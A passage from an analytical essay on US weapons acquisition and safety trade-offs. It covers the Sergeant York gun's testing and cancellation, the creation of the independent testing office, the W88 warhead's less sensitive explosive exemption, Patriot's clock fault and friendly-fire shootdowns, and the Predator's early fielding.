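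The simulated battles produced 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. The Army compared the losses of a force defended by Sergeant Yorks with those of a force defended by Vulcans, and the new gun would pass if losses to air attack were 27 to 36 per cent lower. The pass mark was relative to another American gun and did not limit total losses, so the Sergeant York could pass even if the enemy destroyed most of the force.

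Evaluators disagreed about the outcome. The Army centre that ran the trials thought 51 trials were too few and their conditions too varied, so it gave more weight to the roughly 1,200 occasions on which a Sergeant York had a chance to engage an aircraft, and judged the gun ineffective. Occasions within one trial shared the same crews, weather and ground, so they provide less evidence than 1,200 independent occasions would. The Army's operational test agency instead analysed whole trials, excluded those in which the aircraft had posed no threat, and found that the gun met the pass mark. The Army's official position was that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan.

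The Pentagon later told GAO that the centre's report was only a quick first look and that the later evaluations used more and better data. But the test agency had reduced an already small sample.

The Pentagon's new operational testing office studied the same data. It agreed that the gun improved on the Vulcan but found that it did not protect friendly forces adequately and broke down too often to be suitable for combat. The Army and the testing office were partly answering different questions. Weinberger accepted the office's assessment.

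### From four kilometres to six

The threat had also changed. FAS's *M247 Sergeant York DIVAD* reports that the Soviet Union was fitting its Mi-24 Hind helicopter with a longer-range anti-tank missile. Intelligence reports from the war in Afghanistan described a helicopter that could hover six kilometres from a target and fire guided missiles. European Stars and Stripes reported that the Pentagon's idea of what the gun should do had begun to shift even before the Army chose Ford in 1981, but the contract still specified a range of four kilometres.

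James Ambrose, the under secretary of the Army, said the service had pointed out that a gun with a range of four kilometres could not hit anything at six. It had also argued that the new threat was largely theoretical, because Europe's hills and clouds would make it hard for Soviet pilots to hit anything from that distance. Pentagon officials overruled the Army and made six kilometres the standard. In the 1985 trials, pilots playing the Soviet side could hover at that distance, beyond the gun's range, and they destroyed much of the force it was protecting.

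Weinberger cited this gap between four and six kilometres when he cancelled the programme. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe*, he also said that the tests had shown only "marginal improvements" over existing air defence weapons and that stopping would save $3 billion. The Pentagon had already spent $1.8 billion.

A relative-advantage requirement can therefore make a buyer stricter. The Soviet threat was a reason to start production in 1982, before the tests were complete, but by 1985 it had become a reason to stop. If the requirement had stayed at four kilometres, the Army could have kept repairing the gun until it met the contract. But this strictness applied to fighting performance. One of the more serious specifications the gun missed was for a safety feature, an audible warning that the turret was about to turn. Without it, the driver was in danger if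 his head was sticking out of the hatch. Weinberger's reported reasons for cancelling the gun do not include this hazard.

### Whether the gun failed on its own terms

The other explanation for the cancellation is that the Sergeant York was a bad gun. It reacted too slowly to targets within four kilometres, and it broke down too often regardless of which missiles the Soviet Union had. According to Time, Congress had also agreed to fund more guns only if Weinberger certified that they met the contract's performance specifications. The gun missed 22 of them, so he could hardly have certified it even if Soviet helicopters had stayed within its range.

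Accelerated procurement does not fully explain these faults. The Army used a similar strategy for the Multiple Launch Rocket System and fielded it in just over six years. That weapon was much simpler because it did not have to find and follow moving aircraft. Its plan also included a final operational test before full production. GAO could not separate the harm done by the Sergeant York's hurried schedule from the harm done by its difficult technology.

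The gap in range between the gun and the helicopters probably best explains why Weinberger ended the programme instead of ordering another year of repairs. The gun's faults were enough to hold up the third option, but Ford's warranty obliged it to correct missed specifications without raising the contract price, and the Army still believed that the gun could be made to work. The warranty did not cover performance in operational tests, however, and repairing the radar would not have extended the gun's range by another two kilometres. The Army had considered adding Stinger missiles, but that would have meant paying for a different weapon. Money also mattered, because Congress was pressing Weinberger to cut weak programmes as deficits grew, and a congressional aide told Time that his credibility there depended on this one.

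GAO does not report how many of the losses in the trials came from attacks outside the gun's range, so its account does not show how much the new standard changed the result. The cancellation left soldiers with the Vulcan, which most of the official evaluations had rated below the Sergeant York. A year later the Pentagon announced an $11 billion programme to fill the gap (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

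### Why Congress created the testing office

The operational testing office was less than two years old when the 1985 trials began. Until 1983 the Pentagon's head of testing reported to the official responsible for developing the weapons. In *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, Asman (1983) quoted a congressional aide who compared the department to students who write and grade their own exams. Asman argued that an independent office would delay only weapons that did not work, but this was too optimistic, since testing a good weapon also takes time.

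GAO supported the bill. In its testimony, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, it was concerned that decision-makers were giving test results too little weight because of a programme's national priority, the threat, long lead times and special interests. It did not say how much each factor mattered. The Senate adopted the measure by 91 votes to 5, and it became law on 24 September 1983.

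POGO, a group that monitors government spending, names the Sergeant York and the M16 rifle as reasons for the law in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The M16 had malfunctioned in combat in Vietnam, which reduced units' firepower and led to deaths. POGO quotes a Marine who said that as many as half the rifles failed in some fights, and who knew of at least two Marines killed with jammed rifles within ten feet of the enemy.

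Judging by the dates, the gun seems to have played a smaller part than the M16 in bringing about the law that created an independent testing office. Experts had been calling for such an office since a review panel reported in 1970, seven years before the Sergeant York programme began. The gun's early troubles were public by late 1982 and may have helped win votes, but its worst results came after the law had passed. An earlier history of the law, POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, mentions neither weapon as a cause. It credits a bipartisan group of reformers and GAO's findings that the services were fielding weapons without realistic tests.

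The president appoints the office's director, a civilian, with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any dismissal. Under the original law, quoted in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, operational testing of a major programme could not begin until the director had approved the test plans, including their funding, in writing. The director then had to send the same report to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon was effective and suitable for combat. The director can send observers to tests and see any Pentagon records needed for the work, but cannot run developmental testing.

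The director cannot veto production. Full production has to wait for the director's report, but POGO points out that the secretary can go ahead even if the report describes serious defects. The rule did not cover the Sergeant York, because the Army had decided to produce it before the law passed. The director's office influenced the outcome in 1985 because Weinberger chose its assessment over the Army's. The office has even less power to prevent accidents. Under the current law, the director must ensure that safety concerns found in operational testing reach the programme manager in time to be considered, but those running the programme decide what to do about them.

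## The Trident II warhead and the choice of a less safe explosive

The US Navy developed the submarine-launched Trident II (D5) missile to destroy Soviet missile silos. Its most powerful warhead, the W88, entered the stockpile in 1988. The designers had to stay within fixed limits on accidental nuclear explosions, which applied regardless of what the Soviet Union built. To also meet the demands for range and destructive power created by Soviet defences, they used an explosive that is more likely than the alternative to detonate in a crash or a fire.

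### The limits of 1968

In most nuclear warheads, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a plutonium core called the pit. The explosive crushes the pit to start the nuclear explosion. The worst possible accident is an unintended nuclear explosion. In a less severe accident, the high explosive detonates without setting off a nuclear explosion but scatters plutonium, which can cause cancer if inhaled.

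In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, sent the Atomic Energy Commission numerical limits on accidental nuclear explosions. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints them:

| Situation before launch | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion per warhead over its lifetime |
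| Accident, such as a fire or crash | 1 in a million per warhead per accident |
| High explosive detonates, starting at any one point | 1 in a million of a yield above 4 pounds of TNT |

The first two limits are the Walske criteria, which concern malfunctions in the warhead's components. The third is the one-point safety rule, which the nuclear design must satisfy without relying on a safety device that might fail.

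All three are absolute standards, but they limit different things. For a force of 400 warheads, the first allows a total chance of 1 in 2.5 million over all their lifetimes. The second applies only once an accident has happened, so it doesn't limit the number of accidents.

In 1972, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories found a way to meet the accident limit by placing two switches between the warhead's firing system and any outside source of power. Each switch has less than one chance in a thousand of letting stray energy through. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million. Another component stops working at lower temperatures than the switches, so a fire should disable the warhead before the switches fail.

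The Walske criteria do not cover the scattering of plutonium, and in 1990 the United States still had no numerical limit on it. That October the Department of Energy, which built the warheads, ordered its staff to take measures to prevent scattering, but defined "prevent" as minimising the possibility. The Pentagon's four general safety standards did not mention plutonium. The Pentagon's overall goal, stated in a 1984 directive, was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements".

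### Two kinds of explosive

Warhead designers could choose between conventional high explosive and a newer kind, insensitive high explosive, which entered the stockpile in 1979. The House committee's report compares them:

| | Conventional | Insensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per pound | Higher | About two-thirds as much |
| Shock pressure needed to detonate it | About 20 kilobars | About 90 kilobars |
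| Impact speed needed to detonate it | About 100 mph | About 1,200 to 1,300 mph |
| Behaviour in a violent aircraft crash or fire | Likely to detonate | Unlikely to detonate |

A designer needs about 50 percent more weight of an insensitive explosive than of a more sensitive one to get the same energy. The extra bulk also makes the warhead wider.

The safer explosive makes an accident much less likely to spread plutonium over a large area. A detonation turns the metal into particles small enough to lodge in the lungs and can contaminate about 100 square kilometres, while a fire produces mostly larger particles and contaminates about one square kilometre. Estimates of the cleanup cost after a detonation started at about half a billion dollars. *Notes on Trident Nuclear Weapons Safety* examines a worst case at the submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia, in which the wind carries 10 kilograms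 of plutonium towards Jacksonville, 55 kilometres away. It estimates 5 to 3,300 eventual cancer deaths, depending on the weather and how quickly the particles settle.

In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee urged the government to use insensitive explosive in every future nuclear weapon. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy agreed in 1983 to do so unless a weapon's design and operational requirements ruled it out. The W88 received an exemption.

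### Eight warheads at 7,600 kilometres

Harvey and Michalowski (1994) write in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the exemption followed from the missile's range and payload requirement. The older Trident I could carry eight light 100-kiloton warheads 7,600 kilometres. The Trident II had to carry eight much heavier 475-kiloton warheads just as far.

The Soviet targets were missile silos and underground command bunkers. Earlier submarine missiles could threaten only softer targets such as cities, factories and military bases. Sandia National Laboratories and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Final Weapon Development Report for the W88 Warhead* (1988) also describes destroying hardened targets as the missile's main purpose. The range requirement was a response to the Soviet Union too, because a longer-range missile gives submarines more ocean in which to hide from enemy ships and aircraft. The D5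 therefore had a relative-advantage requirement, although its numerical specifications did not refer to a rival.

The launch tubes of the Navy's Ohio-class submarines limited the missile's size. To fit three rocket stages, the designers ran the third-stage motor through the middle of the warhead compartment, with the warheads in a ring around it. The Air Force had more room in its silos and could put warheads above the motor. The Navy also chose a propellant that gives about 4 per cent more thrust for each pound burned per second. This propellant can detonate, whereas the safer alternative catches fire just as easily but is extremely hard to detonate.

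Each of these choices made the others more dangerous. If a crane dropped a missile during loading, the third stage might detonate and drive fragments into the warheads beside it, and their conventional explosive might then detonate too.

The Navy would have given up fairly little for a safer design:

| Safer choice | Price in performance |
|---|---|
| Insensitive explosive in the warheads | One of three: a modest cut in yield, a cut of perhaps 10 per cent in range, or seven warheads instead of eight |
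| Safer propellant in the third stage | 100 to 150 nautical miles of range (185 to 280 km), less than 4 per cent |

A 10 per cent cut in range would have shortened it by about 760 kilometres and left the submarines with less ocean to patrol. With seven warheads instead of eight on each of its 24 missiles, a submarine would have carried 168 warheads rather than 192.

The second reason for the 1983 decision was that officials judged insensitive explosive would bring almost no safety benefit, because submarine bases are isolated and the Navy's missiles are well protected during handling. Under the break-even rule, the Soviet targets increased what the Navy would lose by using the safer explosive, and the isolation of the bases reduced what it would gain. Harvey and Michalowski report that the weapons laboratories could not reach the required yield with insensitive explosive within the Pentagon's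 limits on size and weight. The requirement for range and yield is therefore better documented as a cause here than the threat was for the Sergeant York, where a contract deadline drove the decision to start production. But if officials had expected a large safety benefit, they might have accepted seven warheads.

### The Drell panel

In 1990, concern about two older types of weapon, a bomber-launched missile and nuclear artillery shells, led the House Armed Services Committee to ask the physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes for an independent review. They reported that December.

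The panel found that no American nuclear weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and that none had scattered plutonium since 1968. But only 52 per cent of the stockpile had the modern switches, and 25 per cent had insensitive explosive. Safety experts had worried about the SRAM-A, a bomber-launched missile, since 1974, yet it stayed on alert aircraft until June 1990. The panel attributed such delays to an upgrade programme with a limited budget, under which producing new weapons took priority.

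Until the late 1980s, designers could model a warhead's detonation in only two dimensions. Better computers then made three-dimensional models possible, and these showed that the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was higher than expected for some warheads. The panel discussed this finding only in a classified section. The designers of the W88 had made their main choices before three-dimensional models existed.

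The panel found that nobody had enough data to tell whether, or how well, the W88 warhead and its missile met modern safety standards. It did not call the W88 unsafe, but it wanted those who said a system was safe to bear the burden of proof. Production of the W88 had stopped because the Rocky Flats plant, which made the pits, had shut down. The panel asked the government to decide whether to resume production or use the pause to redesign the system with insensitive explosive, a fire-resistant pit and a safer third-stage propellant.

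It also pointed to a cheaper remedy, which was to attach the warheads after the missiles had been lowered into the submarine. The Navy normally loaded missiles with the warheads already attached, so an accident during loading could set them off.

### How safe the W88 was

Defenders of the stockpile could point to its overall record. *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, by Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called the record on nuclear explosions perfect over 45 years. A House committee chairman had requested the report in July 1990, before the panel reported. Britain was also buying Trident, and a minister told its parliament that all three panel members had testified that the American stockpile was safe (Hansard, 1991). Neither point settles whether the W88 was safe, as it had been in service for only a short time.

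The Navy's argument about isolated bases was more relevant but open to doubt. Harvey and Michalowski warned that prevailing winds could carry plutonium from a base to populated areas.

The laboratories had already tested the W88's one-point safety. According to their 1988 report, they detonated the explosive in the warhead's first stage underground, and there was almost no nuclear reaction. The argument that the warhead met the one-in-a-million limit still relied mainly on calculation.

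The same report admits that the warhead failed to meet another requirement. If damage breaks two seals and water gets in, a nuclear chain reaction can start in the warhead's second stage. This would produce heat and radiation, as a crude reactor does, but not a nuclear explosion. The laboratories wrote that most similar high-yield warheads had the same problem, and the Navy fielded the W88 anyway, in effect accepting the risk. An unnamed critic later disputed the Department of Energy's assurance to the Senate that such flooding would require the loss of a submarine. The critic argued that a handling accident beside the water could also flood the warhead, and that the United States had in any case lost two nuclear submarines in 35 years.

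### Whether the fixed limits held

Officials appear to have held the W88 to the Walske criteria and one-point safety, which limit the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, despite the Navy's requirement for range and yield. Weaker limits might have given the designers more freedom. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published in 1995 by the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the laboratory, judged the weapons that the United States then planned to keep fully protected against accidental nuclear explosions.

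But the layout of the D5 created a danger that the one-point rule was not designed for. Fragments from the third stage could hit a warhead in several places at once. Harvey and Michalowski wrote that, in the worst case, an impact could produce a nuclear explosion equal to several tens of tons of TNT, thousands of times the four-pound limit. The panel also thought it physically impossible to confirm a risk of one in a million for every kind of accident.

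The Navy gave up safety mainly where no numerical limit applied. If Walske had also limited the chance of scattering plutonium to one in a million per accident, the W88 could hardly have met that limit, because its conventional explosive is likely to detonate in a violent crash. The Navy would then have needed a different warhead or an open waiver. Without a limit, officials could treat the risk of scattering plutonium as a question of judgement.

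A government may reasonably accept a higher risk of scattering plutonium than of a nuclear explosion, because scattered plutonium would, as the panel acknowledged, do far less harm. But the government accepted this risk without the data needed to estimate how large it was.

### The explosive after the Cold War

The redesign never happened. Harvey and Michalowski estimated that it would cost several billion dollars and require a few nuclear tests but have only minor effects on operations, especially if each missile carried fewer warheads. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Harvey and Michalowski also thought that the end of the Cold War had made the public less tolerant of risk. In a passage that the Stanford University News Service quoted in 1993, they wrote that Trident would have survived the political effects of a major accident five years earlier but probably no longer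 would.

By 2020 each missile carried only four or five warheads, which left room for a bulkier explosive, according to Physics Today's *Take your pick* (2020). The original reason for the exemption had therefore largely gone, but the Navy kept conventional explosive when it had the chance to switch. Jacobson's *Nuclear Weapons Council Debating Expanding Scope of W88 Alt 370* (2014) reported that the admiral in charge of the Navy's nuclear missiles wanted to replace the ageing explosive with new explosive of the same conventional kind during work already planned on the W88's firing system. The admiral said this would extend the warhead's life and postpone a full refurbishment, and spoke of heavy pressure on costs.

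Replacing the explosive added about $530 million to a $1.5 billion programme, Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported. Jacobson (2015), in *‘Problem’ With High Explosive Driving W88 Warhead CHE Refresh*, attributed the decision largely to an unspecified problem with the warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now builds American warheads, said that fresh explosive would improve nuclear safety. It finished the last upgraded W88 in December 2025 (NNSA, 2025). The less safe type of explosive, chosen to threaten Soviet silos, was still in use more than 30 years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and by then the recorded reasons for keeping it were money and time.

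The next submarine warhead, the W93, may end the exemption. NNSA (2023) says that the W93 will "keep pace with future adversary threats" and have better safety features, and that its main nuclear components will come from designs already in service or previously tested. The agency's fact sheet does not name the explosive, but The Washington Times (2024) reported that the W93 will use an insensitive one and weigh less than today's warheads, which would let missiles fly farther. Insensitive explosive normally adds weight, so the designers would have to save weight elsewhere, perhaps by accepting a lower yield than the W88's. The Navy's programme entered full engineering development in 2026, according to Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026).

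The shortage of space could return. *Envisioning the W93* (Spivey, 2021) reports that the Navy's 14 current submarines carry 20 missiles each and that at least 12 new ones will carry 16 each. With 12 submarines, the total would fall from 280 missiles to 192. The head of Strategic Command, which plans nuclear operations, expected the number of warheads on each submarine to fall too. But if a future commander wanted to keep today's number of warheads at sea, each missile would need six or seven, close to the eight per missile that ruled out the safer explosive in 1983.

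## Patriot software in 1991 and 2003

The U.S. Army built the Patriot air defence system to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, but first fired it in war at Iraqi ballistic missiles. In February 1991 a software fault kept a Patriot battery from engaging a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft that they took for missiles, killing three airmen. The safety margin against shooting down friendly aircraft includes identification signals, separate flight routes, strict rules for classifying radar tracks and time for the crew to think.

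### From Soviet aircraft to Iraqi missiles

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and typically eight launchers with four missiles each. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the official review of the 1991 failure, describes the original task as stopping aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2, about 1,500 miles an hour. A battery would stay in one place for only a few hours, to avoid detection. The system could not stop a ballistic missile when the Army issued it to units in Germany in 1985.

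The Army added that ability in two steps. The first, completed in 1988, changed only the software, so that the radar could track specific Soviet missiles. Davis (1992) told Congress in GAO's testimony, *Operation Desert Storm*, that this let a battery defend itself but not destroy an incoming warhead. The second upgrade, PAC-2, added a faster fuse and larger fragments. In early trials, the Army used American missiles as stand-ins for enemy ones. According to the Army's own history, *The Patriot Air Defense System*, a Patriot intercepted a Lance battlefield missile in 1986 and another Patriot, flown to mimic a modern tactical missile, in 1987.

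Patriot was required to outperform particular missiles belonging to one rival. Iraq had bought Soviet Scud missiles and altered them. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues explain in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999) that Iraqi engineers cut the warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to 300 and lengthened the fuel tanks, which doubled the range to about 600 kilometres. The new missile, the Al-Hussein, flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, against 5,200 to 5,900 for the Soviet missile that Patriot's designers had planned for. It also tended to break up on the way down, so five missiles could look like fifteen on a radar screen.

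When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Patriot could not engage Iraq's Al-Hussein missile. The Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, changed the software in less than a week. Only three PAC-2 missiles existed, all in use for testing, and the Army flew them to Saudi Arabia with "experimental" still stencilled on their sides. The haste is easy to defend, because the alternative was to leave the troops with no missile defence. Engineers had modified the software six times by the end of the war.

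### The clock at Dhahran

Once Patriot's radar had found a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be when the radar next looked and searched only a small area around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* describes the resulting values as slightly truncated, with an error proportional to the time on the clock.

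GAO's figures match a value of one-tenth cut off after 23 binary places, which is too small by about 0.0000000954. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

A missile flying at 2,000 metres per second covers nearly 700 metres in that time. GAO gives the growth of the error:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
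|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target lay outside the gate, and the system could no longer track it.

The flaw was almost harmless in the war the designers had expected. After a battery had run for three hours, its gate for a Mach 2 aircraft would have shifted by about seven metres. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in fixed positions and ran for days against targets that flew three times as fast, which made the error about a hundred times larger. Army officials had assumed that nobody would run a battery continuously for even eight hours. After the war they ran an endurance test to look for other problems with long run times. A similar test before the war could have exposed this flaw.

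The first warning came from Israel, whose commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders refused to do so for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February 1991 the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The engineers confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. But they thought Israel's use of the system was unusual, and they did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. A simple calculation would have shown that the shift would reach 50 per cent, the point of failure, after 20 hours.

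On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Four days later, a battery guarding the air base at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. It did not engage the Scud that hit a warehouse converted into barracks, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

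The crew could have managed without the new software by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Doing so every eight hours would have put the battery out of action for about 0.3 per cent of the time. By 25 February the project office knew the cause of the fault and had written a remedy. Poor communication therefore explains these deaths better than pressure to counter the Scuds does, although the threat helps to explain why the batteries ran for so long.

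### How many missiles Patriot stopped

Nobody can say that a battery with an accurate clock would have saved the soldiers, because Patriot's success rate is disputed. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, once put the record at 33 out of 33, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* The Army's overall figure then fell from 96 per cent in March 1991 to 69 per cent in May and 59 per cent in April 1992. These percentages refer to about 44 Iraqi missiles at which crews fired at least one Patriot.

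A later review, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found that only about 9 per cent of engagements had strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud. Another 16 per cent had weaker evidence. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

The Army's evidence of the Patriot's success was poor. Its computers could record a kill when a Patriot had exploded up to six times too far from its target. The Army also counted a lack of reported ground damage as a sign of success, although some units had never looked for damage.

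Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT turned to television footage instead. They judged 27 to 29 of the encounters and found no case of a Patriot destroying a warhead. At a congressional hearing, the physicist Peter Zimmerman objected that a Scud moves tens of metres between video frames, so a perfect interception can look like a late explosion. But Postol and Lewis counted an attempt as a clear miss only if the apparent distance was at least three times that movement.

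Sullivan and colleagues, physicists who reviewed the method without re-measuring the tapes, found most of the objections weak. They noted that a 59 per cent success rate would mean only 18 failures in 44 encounters, while the videos alone appeared to show at least 26. One of the group doubted that the bright object in the footage was always the warhead. Defenders of Patriot argued that so many Scuds would have done far more damage if nothing had stopped them. The true rate was probably well below 59 per cent, but it could have been higher than GAO's 9 per cent, which covers only the encounters with strong proof of success.

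The share of missiles fired at the wrong targets mattered more for friendly aircraft. According to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, crews fired at least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots, or about 71 missiles, at debris or false targets. Davis complained that the project manager's assessment of Patriot's performance left out the extent of this problem. If a programme office counts only the warheads it intercepts, it has little reason to study why crews fire at the wrong targets.

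### Automatic fire

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to destroy Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot had to work in crowded airspace much lower down, where mistakes were more likely. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode.

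The 1991 war changed that advice, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step of an interception. But after Scud debris filled the radar screens over Riyadh, many batteries went back to launching missiles manually. Hawley also heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on automatic mode, but he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Hawley attributes this to complacency after the apparent triumph over the Scuds. If so, the inflated success figures helped weaken the protection of friendly aircraft, because they made the system's automated decisions seem more reliable than they were. The law already required human control over some automated missile defences,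 but Hawley found that developers thought a person sitting at the console was enough.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

About 60 Patriot units took part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their main job was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, found that Patriot certainly stopped eight of the nine threatening Iraqi missiles and probably stopped the ninth.

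On the night of 22 March a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot hit it, killing both crew members. A summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), shows how each protection failed:

| Protection | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification of radar tracks | The definition of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that the Tornado's descent fitted it |
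| Encrypted identification signal (Mode 4) | The aircraft did not reply, probably because of a power failure that gave the crew no warning |
| Unencrypted identification signal (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Information from other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
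| The crew's judgement | The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system |

The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had nevertheless followed their rules of engagement.

Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover those from all over the world. The inquiry wanted a tighter one based on what Iraq was known to have, which would have protected the Tornado. But experience in 1990 favoured a broad definition. Patriot could not engage the Al-Hussein then because its designers had prepared for particular Soviet missiles. A broad definition reduces the risk of missing a weapon that intelligence analysts don't know about, but it also takes in more friendly aircraft. Officials could reasonably choose it,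 but they then needed identification signals that worked.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept Patriot in action before the inquiries had established the cause, but they kept launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before a launch. American naval pilots knew of the danger. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, an F/A-18 pilot, wrote home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns.

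On 2 April 2003 a Patriot shot down White's jet near Karbala, killing him. According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused a launch. The interceptor, a new type with its own radar seeker, hit White's jet while searching for the nonexistent missile.

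The official American account was less specific. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had told the command centre of an incoming missile, and that the published summary did not explain why they were wrong. If Hawley is right, better identification equipment might not have saved White, because the crews were reacting to a false track rather than the jet.

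False tracks had appeared elsewhere. A news article reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures in automated systems, quotes a reporter who was in a Patriot command post when a Raytheon technician ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

### Why known faults stayed in place

The Defense Science Board found that the Mode 4 identification system had performed very poorly in the Iraq war and that many training exercises had already shown the same problem. It could not explain why a lasting repair had never attracted enough support. It also found that air defence units shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than the war in Iraq.

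Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine missiles. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but these two aircraft were among just 11 objects it brought down. In a war against the Soviet Union, with hundreds of incoming missiles, two such errors would have been a much smaller share of the total. Neither the board's summary nor the British one cites a numerical limit on how often Patriot could fire on friendly aircraft, of the kind Walske had set for accidents with nuclear warheads.

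The missile threat explains why Patriot had an automatic mode, why crews learned to fire early and perhaps why the definition of a target was so broad. These choices gave up some protection for friendly aircraft to stop more missiles. But most of the other failures did not improve missile defence. A reliable Mode 4 signal, loaded Mode 1 codes, sensible flight routes and longer training would not have let more Iraqi missiles through. Wartime urgency explains the missing communications equipment, which probably also made it harder for the battery to receive its codes. It does not explain why the identification system had failed in peacetime exercises or why training was cut after 1991.

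The inquiries do not show that a lack of money prevented the repair of Mode 4. But Hawley does blame schedules and funding for a wider problem in which the Pentagon leaves most serious evaluation until a system is nearly finished, when there is rarely time to redesign it. The threat may also have had an indirect effect. A programme judged on interceptions could neglect false engagements without appearing to fail, because they barely reduce performance against enemy missiles.

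That neglect eventually reduced Patriot's military value. After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction did no harm.

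The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control. The Army added checks to its firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 it had not made training much longer. Hawley reported that operational tests of new Patriot software still produced errors like those of 2003, especially when operators faced situations they had not rehearsed.

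## Predator and MRAP, fielded early under threat

The best evidence for fielding equipment before its tests are complete comes from the Predator drone and the MRAP (Mine Resistant Ambush Protected) truck. American forces relied on both in combat while testers were still reporting serious faults. Most of these faults damaged the equipment itself or endangered the troops riding in it, whereas Patriot's errors killed people in aircraft.

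### A drone that failed its test

The Predator is a slow propeller aircraft that a crew on the ground flies by radio and satellite link. It can watch an area for many hours and send back live video. The Pentagon developed it between 1994 and 1996 as a technology demonstration, to see whether it would be useful. The command that tried it wanted more, and the Air Force kept the demonstration aircraft on operations almost continuously while it set up a regular programme. The first system built to the production standard arrived in April 2000, and the operational test followed in October.

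In 2001 the operational testing office found the Predator neither operationally effective nor suitable. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) gives the main shortfalls:

| Measure | Required or expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time on station 400 nautical miles (740 km) from base | 75% | About 60%, using a handover procedure that a commander soon banned |
| Range of the sensors | 30,000 feet | Desired performance only in daylight or at shorter range |
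| Error in locating targets | Within a set limit | About twice the limit beyond 10,000 feet |
| Preventive maintenance | Flights of at least 20 hours | Needed every 19.4 hours on average |
| Critical data links certified | 7 | 3, with the rest untested |

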